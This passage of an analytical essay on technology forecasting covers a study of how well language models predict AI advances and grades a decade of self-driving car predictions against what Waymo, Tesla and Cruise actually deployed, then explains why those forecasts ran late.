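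The yes/no questions probably test fine detail more than foresight, so the results don't show that the advances were unforeseeable. The questions mixed real advances with slightly altered versions that had not happened. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on questions from after its cutoff and about 50% on those from before it, which is close to guessing even where its training data could have included the result.

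The late dates partly result from how the researchers chose the questions. Every dated advance had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 rightly thinks that each of a hundred advances could come any time between 2025 and 2030. Only those that come early get into the test, and on those the forecaster will look too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also report that always naming the average date of the later advances would have beaten every model, but nobody could have known that date beforehand.

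People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same background material on 100 advances in AI. They answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model, and picked the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. But many of the advances had already happened by the time people were asked about them. The researchers acknowledge that some familiarity may have remained, although they told participants to skip any advances they recognized. The experiments with populations and sugar suggest that general knowledge of what AI had since achieved could also have helped, even with advances the participants had never heard of.

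One question in the study avoids these problems because nobody knew the answer when the models made their predictions. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI systems that operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than all the models' predictions.

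## Self-driving cars: what was forecast and what happened

Whether self-driving cars came late depends partly on what counts as one. Engineers sort driving systems by how much a human still has to do, using the J3016 scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 0 the human does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its operating area, which is the set of places, roads and conditions in which it is able and allowed to drive. A level 5 car has no such limits.

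In everyday speech, "self-driving" can describe a supervised, driverless or level 5 car. Tesla's taxis around San Francisco are supervised, because an employee sits in the driver's seat while software drives. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, which have no human inside who can take over but only work in certain cities. A level 5 car could drive from any address to any other. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, no company claimed to have one at the start of 2026.

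The levels also leave out scale. A shuttle that runs along one street and a fleet that covers Los Angeles can both be level 4, so a forecast of "level 4 by 2021" is hard to grade unless it also gives a number of cars or cities.

### How the services grew

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Its main rival was Cruise, owned by General Motors. Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there, and a Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian along the street. Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it permanently in December 2024.

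Waymo kept growing, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in October 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. The later figure comes from a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). Waymo then had over 4,000 driverless cars in 15 American markets, so each car averaged about 18 paid rides a day. More than 1,000 of the cars were in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

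The operating area has also shrunk at times. Waymo started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars had entered construction zones, and resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways. Waymo then suspended its remaining freeway rides, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

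The ban doesn't affect city streets, and it stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents came after Waymo had already made corrections for similar ones in May. Someone who had forecast "driverless taxis on California freeways by the end of 2026" would have been right from November 2025, but not on 31 December 2026 if the ban lasts that long. The resolution criteria would have to specify whether the service only had to start by that date or still be running then.

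Tesla started its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. That October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, to 60 cars by Brooks's estimate. In January 2026 Tesla had 42 cars in Austin and 158 around San Francisco, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint*. By March no more than eight of the Austin cars had run without a monitor, and perhaps only four still did, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

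Tesla's registered fleet then grew fast. Texas's public register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 on 25 November, more than Waymo had in the state. Registered cars are allowed to carry riders, but not all of them necessarily do. About half of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began taking paying passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas in November.

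In mid-November Tesla extended its service to 24 hours a day in eight cities in Texas and Florida, while the San Francisco cars remained supervised, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Musk had promised 500 cars in Austin alone by the end of 2025, but all of Texas had 589 registered Teslas in early October 2026.

### What companies and officials forecast

Lists of failed predictions usually give a name, a year and a few words. The original statements are often vaguer than the lists suggest, and sometimes more careful.

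At the signing of a California law on autonomous vehicles in September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said one could "count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience the cars, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. In *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, newspaper columnist Naughton (2012) took this as a plan to have them on the market in five years. But MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported a prediction that they would be commercially available within a decade. Reports of the same event therefore implied target dates of 2017 and 2022, and Waymo's Phoenix service opened between them.

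Nissan (2013) announced that it would have "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020", and its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, committed himself to the date. The announcement promised "true independence" for old and disabled people, which sounds like a promise of driverless cars. A year later, Nissan's *Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for autonomous drive technologies* (2014) explained that drivers would remain in control and "at the wheel", unlike in the completely self-driving cars that others were testing. Under the timetable, cars would change lanes on their own in 2018 and cross city intersections without the driver's intervention before the end of the decade. Citing Ghosn as having promised driverless cars by 2020 leaves out the 2014 clarification.

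Ford made a more specific forecast in August 2016, when it announced that it intended to have a "high-volume" level 4 car, with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, in a commercial ride service in 2021. A later Ford web page said that the car would work within geo-fenced areas, whose boundaries are set on a digital map. This was broadly consistent with the announcement, since level 4 allows such limits.

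A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride company Lyft, published an essay on the future of transport. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, an extract from the essay, he expected autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years and private car ownership to all but end in major American cities by 2025. According to CNN Money's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016), he also expected every Lyft ride to be autonomous in ten years, or by September 2026.

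BuzzFeed News' *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says* mentions that Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, had toured Silicon Valley and ridden in Google's cars. In an interview that autumn, Foxx said that by 2021 autonomous vehicles would be in operation across the country "in ways that we [only] imagine today", which is hard to test. According to Supply Chain 247's *The Future of America Transportation is Driverless*, he also made a prediction that can be checked, that families would be able to walk out of their homes and call a vehicle to take them to work.

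Musk made the most forecasts. In October 2015 he said that fully autonomous cars were about three years away, and by December he had shortened this to two, as Electrek (2015) noted. The December interview, in Fortune (2015), includes caveats that the lists tend to omit. Musk expected regulators to need another year, and in some places five years or more. He also meant a car less likely to have an accident than a human driver, which is more than level 4 requires. In a January 2016 post, reproduced by Fortune (2016), he wrote that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York.

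At the October talk, Musk had suggested measuring progress in AI by whether one's predictions move closer or further away each year. His own had stopped moving closer by June 2016, when he repeated the two-year timeline, according to Fortune (2016). If he meant two years from then, the predicted date had slipped by six months in six months.

In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million robotaxis the following year. The next month, Brooks's *AGI has been delayed* quoted a report that described the forecast slightly differently, as a million cars with self-driving hardware, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". In July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed.

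| Who and when | Claim | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Uber passengers in Pittsburgh could ride in self-driving cars with a backup driver at the wheel |
| Ghosn, August 2013 | Nissan is ready with several "Autonomous Drive" models | 2020 | Nissan sold cars that steered themselves on highways under a driver's supervision |
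| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | Teslas needed an attentive driver |
| Musk, January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | January 2018 | Not possible |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume level 4 car without pedals in a ride service | 2021 | No such Ford in service |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | September 2021 | Humans drove nearly all Lyft rides |
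| Foxx, autumn 2016 | Autonomous cars operate across the country, and families can call one from home | 2021 | The public could call a driverless car in the Phoenix suburbs |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that need nobody's attention | End of 2020 | None |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in parts of Austin and the San Francisco area, home to at most 3% of Americans, with safety monitors |

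### Sceptics and people who bet

The nine forecasts in the table are famous because they failed, so they are weak evidence of what the industry as a whole expected. In October 2015 Fortune (2015) wrote that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. Leftlane News' *Musk* put the consensus among established carmakers at 2025 to 2030 and described Musk's two-year forecast as "extremely ambitious". That consensus holds up well. Tesla has invited some customers to buy Cybercabs for their own use, with deliveries planned for December 2026, at first mainly in Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). National Review reported that the journalist Tim Lee, who doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, made a bet about it with another journalist, Ryan Avent.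 The bet was about cars being *widely* available to people without a driving licence, and a few private Cybercabs in Texas would be only a start towards that.

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, stated a goal in 2015 that was more ambitious than his later forecast. The goal was that his 12-year-old son would not need a driving licence, which gave him about four years. Lists that treat this goal as a forecast make the same mistake as with McCarthy's ten-year plan for AI. By 2019 Urmson expected small-scale deployment of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and robot cars in a handful of cities in five to ten, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. Waymo was operating in three cities at the end of 2024, so this forecast was about right.

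In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets. Christiano (2023) reports in *Self driving car bets* that he lost. He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018. His 2016 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

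Readers disagreed about how badly he had lost. One listed cities where Cruise was operating or had announced plans, plus a few inferred from its job advertisements. Another counted eight and asked whether they qualified for the bet. Others answered that San Francisco had a waiting list and that many Cruise users there could only ride between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. in half the city. Only Phoenix clearly qualified. He lost the bet because even the generous count was below ten.

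Christiano now thinks that 30–40% would have been a reasonable forecast on the evidence of 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He wrote this after learning the result, so hindsight may have lowered the figure, but he kept the original 60% next to it. He also disputes the common view that everyone was wildly optimistic. He recalls that almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and that three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He was writing seven years later, but the press reports from 2015 support his account, as does the fact that about a dozen times someone was willing to bet against him at even odds.

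A reader then asked for a new forecast. Christiano gave a median of two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. He had first written two years, but changed it within a minute. His median date was therefore about January 2026, when Waymo was in five cities. By November it was in San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Denver, Dallas, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, all among the 50 largest, and in several other places. His median was early by less than a year.

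#### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For driverless taxis in the United States the main ones were:

- a service in a major city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021
- services covering larger areas in ten major cities, no earlier than 2025
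- services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities, no earlier than 2028
- a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major city, even in a restricted area, no earlier than 2032.

He also predicted that no driverless taxis would serve every street in Greenwich Village, New York, before 2035.

"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than Musk's. A forecast of "no earlier than 2021" stays correct even if the event never happens, but it doesn't indicate that the wait will be much longer. Brooks acknowledges this and says that his list was, overall, a little too optimistic. He has left his 2018 wording unchanged, so readers can check his grades against it.

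The dispute is about the last item on the list. Brooks admitted in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his forecast date. But he does not count it, because staff in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck. In his view, "self-driving" originally meant that nobody was driving remotely either, and level 4 implies the same. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for such achievements.

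Brooks has some evidence that remote human help matters. Cruise admitted that humans had intervened a few percent of the time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm, and that the power cut had created a backlog of these requests. Brooks says remote staff are believed to give advice every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure. The cost of remote staff also offsets some of the savings from not paying drivers, which were one of the main reasons for building driverless taxis.

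There are also good arguments for counting remotely assisted taxis as self-driving. The current version of J3016 distinguishes remote driving, where a person steers from a distance, from remote assistance, where a person advises the car but the car drives. A level 4 car can have assistance. Brooks says that this help is different from a driver putting their hands back on the wheel. In his 2018 prediction, he didn't mention remote staff and said only that the service would do what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already did. From the passenger's side Waymo mostly does that, though Brooks complains that it picks him up where it chooses and rarely drops him at his door. A remotely assisted taxi should probably count for a forecast about what people can buy, but whether it counts for one about labour costs depends on the figure the companies don't disclose.

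His other dates look likely to hold. Waymo reached its tenth city in 2026, after his date of 2025. It was in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It would have to be in 50 of the biggest cities by the end of 2027 to prove his date of 2028 wrong.

Brooks's forecasts about Tesla have been less accurate. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never happened. Eight months later that taxi, the Cybercab, was carrying passengers in Austin. Tesla had missed its own dates for ten years, but Brooks was still too pessimistic about it.

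#### The bet for 2030

In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood made a well-known bet, still open, on whether level 5 self-driving cars will be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will. The stake is $10,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* specifies that the car must do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies, and that the passenger only chooses a destination. It defines "major cities" as any of the ten most populous US cities.

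Carmack could lose this bet even if driverless taxis become common across the country. Waymo already serves at least four of the ten cities (Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Diego and Dallas), but its cars are level 4, and a car that isn't allowed on the freeway doesn't drive under all conditions. The terms are also ambiguous. "Any of the top 10" could mean that one city is enough, and J3016 defines level 5 but gives no test for it, so the two bettors might disagree about whether to accept a company's own claim that its cars are level 5.

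### Grading the forecasts twice

The table below gives each forecast two grades, one on its literal terms and one on a looser reading that accepts a weaker kind of self-driving or a smaller scale.

| Forecast | Literal terms | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brin 2012 | Missed by about three years | Met, if a ride with a backup driver counts |
| Ghosn 2013 | Missed, since no Nissan crossed city intersections on its own | Met, if supervised highway driving counts |
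| Musk 2015 | Missed | Missed, even with five extra years for regulators |
| Musk, January 2016 | Missed | Missed |
| Ford 2016 | Missed | Missed by Ford, though Waymo had a small level 4 service |
| Zimmer 2016 | Missed | Missed |
| Foxx 2016 | Missed, since one metropolitan area is not the country | Met in the Phoenix suburbs |
| Musk 2019 | Missed | Arguable, if the hardware alone counts |
| Musk, July 2025 | Missed | Missed |
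| Christiano 2016 (60% on ten cities by July 2023) | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Brooks 2018 (ten cities no earlier than 2025) | Correct | Correct |
| Brooks 2018 (arbitrary stops no earlier than 2032) | Correct so far, if "driverless" rules out remote help | Wrong by about eight years |

Some choices in the table are debatable. Ghosn's literal grade relies on the 2014 timetable because the 2013 announcement included no description of what an "Autonomous Drive" car would do. Brin's forecast passes even when graded literally if the version with a ten-year deadline is accurate and a taxi service counts as commercially available.

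The forecasts that fail on both readings are mostly those that named a quantity. "Most Lyft rides" and "half the population" are too specific to fit what happened. Even in November 2026, Tesla's Texas fleet had 1,556 registered cars, less than a fifth of one percent of the million that Musk had forecast for 2020. Brin and Foxx used looser wording and can claim to have been right because some people somewhere were riding in some kind of self-driving car. Musk's 2019 forecast includes a number but can still be defended, because in the version Brooks quoted, the million refers to cars with certain hardware, whether or not they drive themselves.

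The safety condition that Musk added in 2015 could also be loosened, but his forecast would still be wrong. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so a car of the kind Musk described may well exist, but it isn't a Tesla and it came years after 2017. In March 2026, Jalopnik put the crash rate of Tesla's taxis at four times that of human drivers, when nearly all the taxis still had monitors on board.

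Under a looser definition of "self-driving", the people who forecast an early arrival look better and the sceptics look worse. If remotely assisted taxis count, Foxx gets partial credit for Phoenix, and Brooks was wrong by eight years about San Francisco. If they don't, Brooks's date of 2032 still stands and Foxx gets no credit. It would be unfair to judge the two by different definitions.

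## Why the self-driving forecasts missed, and which reasons were known beforehand

Nearly every reason people now give for the late arrival of driverless cars was in print before the deadlines passed, and several were in print before the forecasts. This doesn't prove the forecasters should have known better, because every new technology has a published list of unsolved problems, and after a failure it is easy to pick out the ones that turned out to matter. So we should also ask how much weight people gave each reason at the time, and whether it caused the delay.

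### Rare situations

A car that handles 99.9% of miles without trouble completes 99% of its ten-mile trips, because 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99. Anyone who takes a single ride will probably be impressed. But over 10,000 miles the same car fails about ten times. A failure can be anything from a needless stop to a crash. Waymo's fleet now covers more than four million miles a week (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). If it handled only 99.9% of those miles without trouble, it would fail more than 4,000 times a week.

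A short demonstration can't distinguish a good self-driving car from a much worse one. A car that fails once every 100 miles still completes 90% of its ten-mile trips. A smooth ride is almost as likely in the worse car, so it should hardly change a forecast. Human drivers also set a high standard. In Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (June 2016), Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that crashes in the United States injured someone about once in 64,000 hours of driving and killed someone about once in 3.3 million hours.

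Engineers call unusual situations edge cases. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car meets one fairly often. They are hard for machine learning because it relies on examples. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a system trained only on images of sunny days, which differ statistically from images of rainy days. Test driving also uncovers edge cases slowly. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in tests between 2009 and 2015. An event that happens once in a million miles on average had a 27% chance of never occurring in those tests.

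Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, made this problem public early. In MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google’s Self-Driving Cars* (2014), he acknowledged that the cars had never driven in snow, couldn't detect potholes, couldn't tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, and would miss a police officer waving at them from the roadside. He also said he could set up a construction zone that would confuse the car. Construction zones were still a problem twelve years later, when Waymo paused its freeway rides to fix how its cars handled them.

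Urmson and his critics agreed on the list but disagreed about how long it would take to work through. He suggested that some problems might be unsolved only because the engineers hadn't got to them yet, and he expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner than many people thought. Other researchers told MIT Technology Review that the remaining problems would get harder and harder. At a conference that July, the organizers asked 500 experts when they would let a driverless car take their children to school. Over half chose 2030 or later, and about a tenth said never, according to the magazine's *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google’s Autonomous Cars* (2014).

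In a 2016 interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that self-driving cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto, but warned that a parade might confuse them because they would have little data on parades. In June 2017, Brooks used his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a test in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. Roadworks had once closed the only legal way out at the end of a one-way street, so he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He asked whether an empty car should be allowed to decide to do the same.

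Optimists had already heard these objections. In *Can We Please Stop With the Dimwitted Robot Car Owns*, published in August 2018, the journalist Kevin Drum complained about critics who thought they had spotted problems the developers had missed, and forecast "full-on, no excuses" self-driving cars for 2022 (Drum, 2018). He was probably right that the developers knew about the problems, but people can know about a problem without knowing how many years it will take to solve.

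Even the sceptics were partly surprised by what caused the delay. Brooks (2021) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that his earlier posts had been about deployment problems, which the industry hadn't yet reached because "pretty common aspects of normal driving" had held it up.

### Proving that the cars are safe

In April 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

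Suppose a driverless car has a chance *p* of a fatal accident in any given mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, we set *p* to the human rate and find the distance at which a car that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is tiny. With *p* = 1.09 / 100,000,000, the distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

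That is the easiest version of the test, since it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder versions, and did the same for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
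| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance that the test detects this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Paddock told the trade press that even 10 million test miles wouldn't be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety (Automotive Fleet, *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*).

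Waymo has now driven about as far as the easiest test requires. Its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, and were adding about 50 million every three months, so they passed 275 million in early July. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another driver hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one should count too. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death in 275 million miles about 20% of the time, above the usual cutoff of 5%.

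The comparison is also unfair, in some ways to driverless cars and in others to human drivers. The national death rate covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's safety data covers city streets. The national rate also counts a collision between two cars once and divides by the miles both cars have driven. A driverless fleet's rate includes the whole collision but only the fleet's own miles, which makes the fleet look worse.

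The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of the expected 58). These are the company's own comparisons, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, did a separate study. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin, however, was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

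RAND's argument was widely available before some of the forecasts. Fortune (2016) covered it that April, and Ford, Lyft's John Zimmer and the transportation secretary made their forecasts later that year. But the need to prove safety over 275 million driverless miles can't have delayed the first services, because Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 without driving anything like that many. Federal law didn't require such proof. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a car could meet every federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards didn't address automated driving.

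The difficulty of proving safety is a better explanation for slow growth. A company that can't show in advance that its cars are safe has good reason to start with a few and expand as the evidence comes in. Kalra recommended something similar to Congress in May 2017. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017), she proposed allowing a small number of cars with unconventional designs and raising the limit once they had proved safe on the road.

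### Regulation and accidents

People paid plenty of attention to regulation beforehand, perhaps too much. In 2014 John Leonard, who works on autonomous driving at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that academics were constantly fighting the assumption that only legal and regulatory issues remained. In his December 2015 forecast, Musk likewise allowed only two years for the technology, plus extra years for regulators.

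Some rules did stand in the way. Companies needed a federal exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals, such as the one Ford planned, and each exemption covered at most 2,500 cars a year. A House bill would have allowed 25,000 driverless cars in the first year and up to 100,000 in each of the next three, according to Wolf Street's *What Will Self-Driving Cars Do to the Housing Market?* (2017). But a driverless car with ordinary controls could meet the federal standards without an exemption, and by September 2017, 22 states had passed laws on autonomous vehicles. If regulation had been the main obstacle, thousands of finished cars would probably have been waiting for permission, and there is little sign of that.

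Accidents are a better explanation, though they affected some companies much more than others. In January 2017 Brooks guessed in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars* that the public would accept far fewer deaths from self-driving cars than from human drivers, and that this would delay adoption. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber stopped its road tests for months. A Cruise car's crash in October 2023 led to the closure of the company, which was Waymo's main rival, but most of the deadlines had already passed by then.

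### Cost and local expansion

Before the deadlines, people mostly mentioned cost as a reason to expect driverless taxis. The driver is a taxi company's main labour cost, so removing the driver should make rides cheap. Kalra told Congress that, by some estimates, a shared driverless car could cost 30% to 90% less per mile than owning a car or taking a taxi.

The savings have been harder to achieve than this suggests. The cars need expensive sensors and people to help them remotely, and they also drive around empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles in the state's latest data had no passenger. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so not all of this is a disadvantage. When Uber gave up its self-driving division in December 2020, it also handed over $400 million.

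A few people warned early about costs. Shladover wrote in 2016 that carmakers couldn't simply add backup systems as aircraft makers do, because ordinary people had to be able to afford the cars. In his 2018 list, Brooks named the price of sensors as a key predictor of when driverless taxi services would spread to ten cities. High costs are a good explanation for why driverless taxis are still a small part of the market, but not for why the first service took until 2020, since companies were willing to lose money for years.

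Expansion has also gone city by city, which is slow for a technology that people often compared with software, since an app that works in one city usually works in the next. Google's cars needed a detailed map of every route. To make one, a special vehicle had to drive the route several times, and then computers and people went through the data metre by metre. By August 2014, Google had mapped a few thousand of the country's millions of miles of road, and Urmson saw no "particular roadblocks" to mapping the rest.

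Local driving habits were also a problem. Marcus pointed out in 2016 that a system that had learned among Palo Alto's relaxed drivers might not cope with New York. Twelve years after Urmson's comment, Waymo's cars still drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some of the largest American cities are also reluctant to let them in, partly because of traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs.

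The need for local mapping was therefore public two years before Zimmer forecast that most Lyft rides would be autonomous by 2021. Optimists seem to have underrated this reason more than any other. It matters little for a forecast of the first driverless taxi, but a great deal for forecasts about most rides or half the population.

### Incentives and the planning fallacy

Companies often announce targets, and readers take them for forecasts. A manager may sensibly set a date with only a 30% chance of being met, because it makes engineers and suppliers work faster. An ambitious date can also attract investors. In 2014 Google made no public forecast of when fully autonomous cars would arrive, and Urmson described his own target date as a "personal deadline".

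Shladover wrote in a 2016 article that marketing departments worded their material so that readers could interpret it as promising either more or less automation, and that journalists preferred the most optimistic forecasts because they were more exciting. He used to say that level 5 cars would not be feasible until after 2040, but people started quoting him as saying that they would arrive in 2040. By 2016 he had changed his answer to 2075.

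Musk is the usual example of someone who gained from optimistic forecasts. Brooks argues that Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis helped Tesla's share price, and that his new forecasts in July and December 2020 helped it again. But Tesla's shares rose for other reasons too, and a forecast that benefits the forecaster can still be sincere.

Past failures didn't remove the incentive. In January 2022, General Motors, the Chinese carmaker Geely and the technology company Mobileye all promised that people could buy their own self-driving cars within the decade, perhaps as early as 2024, according to *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars*. Sceptics can have commercial motives too. George Hotz, who called the self-driving industry "a scam" in 2022, ran a company selling a driver-assistance system as a cheaper alternative to self-driving cars.

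The planning fallacy can lead even honest forecasters to predict dates that are too early. It is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. People tend to imagine the steps of their plan and leave out the things that could go wrong. If a project needs ten independent tasks, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten finish on time is only about 35%.

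In January 2021, Brooks refused to accept the Covid pandemic as an excuse for failed forecasts that had come due in 2020. In his view, forecasts are too optimistic because forecasters underestimate the uncertainties in bringing a technology to market, and Covid was just one more unexpected problem. Of the 21 industry forecasts he had saved in March 2017, 12 had already passed their dates, and none had come true.

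In IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, Brooks wrote that the work would take longer than many proponents "realize or are prepared to admit". Those who didn't realize it may have been subject to the planning fallacy, while those who didn't admit it were probably responding to incentives. It is hard to tell which applied to whom without private forecasts from the same people to compare with their public ones.

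Neither explanation fits Paul Christiano, who was not selling cars or forecasting his own project. He gave a 60% probability to a forecast that failed and bet his own money on it. He may have relied too much on how quickly the cars had visibly improved.

### Hindsight in both directions

Within three weeks in October 2022, several publications declared that self-driving cars had failed. *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022) cited "an emerging consensus of experts" that the $100 billion spent on the industry had produced little progress. The blogger Atrios (2022) quoted the article as proof of having been right all along. Oreskovic (2022) titled an article *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Hits a Bump in the Road* (2022) quoted a Bloomberg columnist who concluded that robotic driving "was always better off" with venture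 capitalists than with stock-market investors.

Etherington (2022) gave the most sweeping version in the TechCrunch article *It’s time to admit self-driving cars aren’t going to happen*. He wrote that the evidence had been mounting "for years now, if not decades", meaning evidence that the cars would not be everywhere within our lifetimes. He didn't claim to have seen the failure coming, and he admitted having been very optimistic himself. But if the evidence had really been mounting for decades, it is hard to see why he and so many others had been optimistic for so long.

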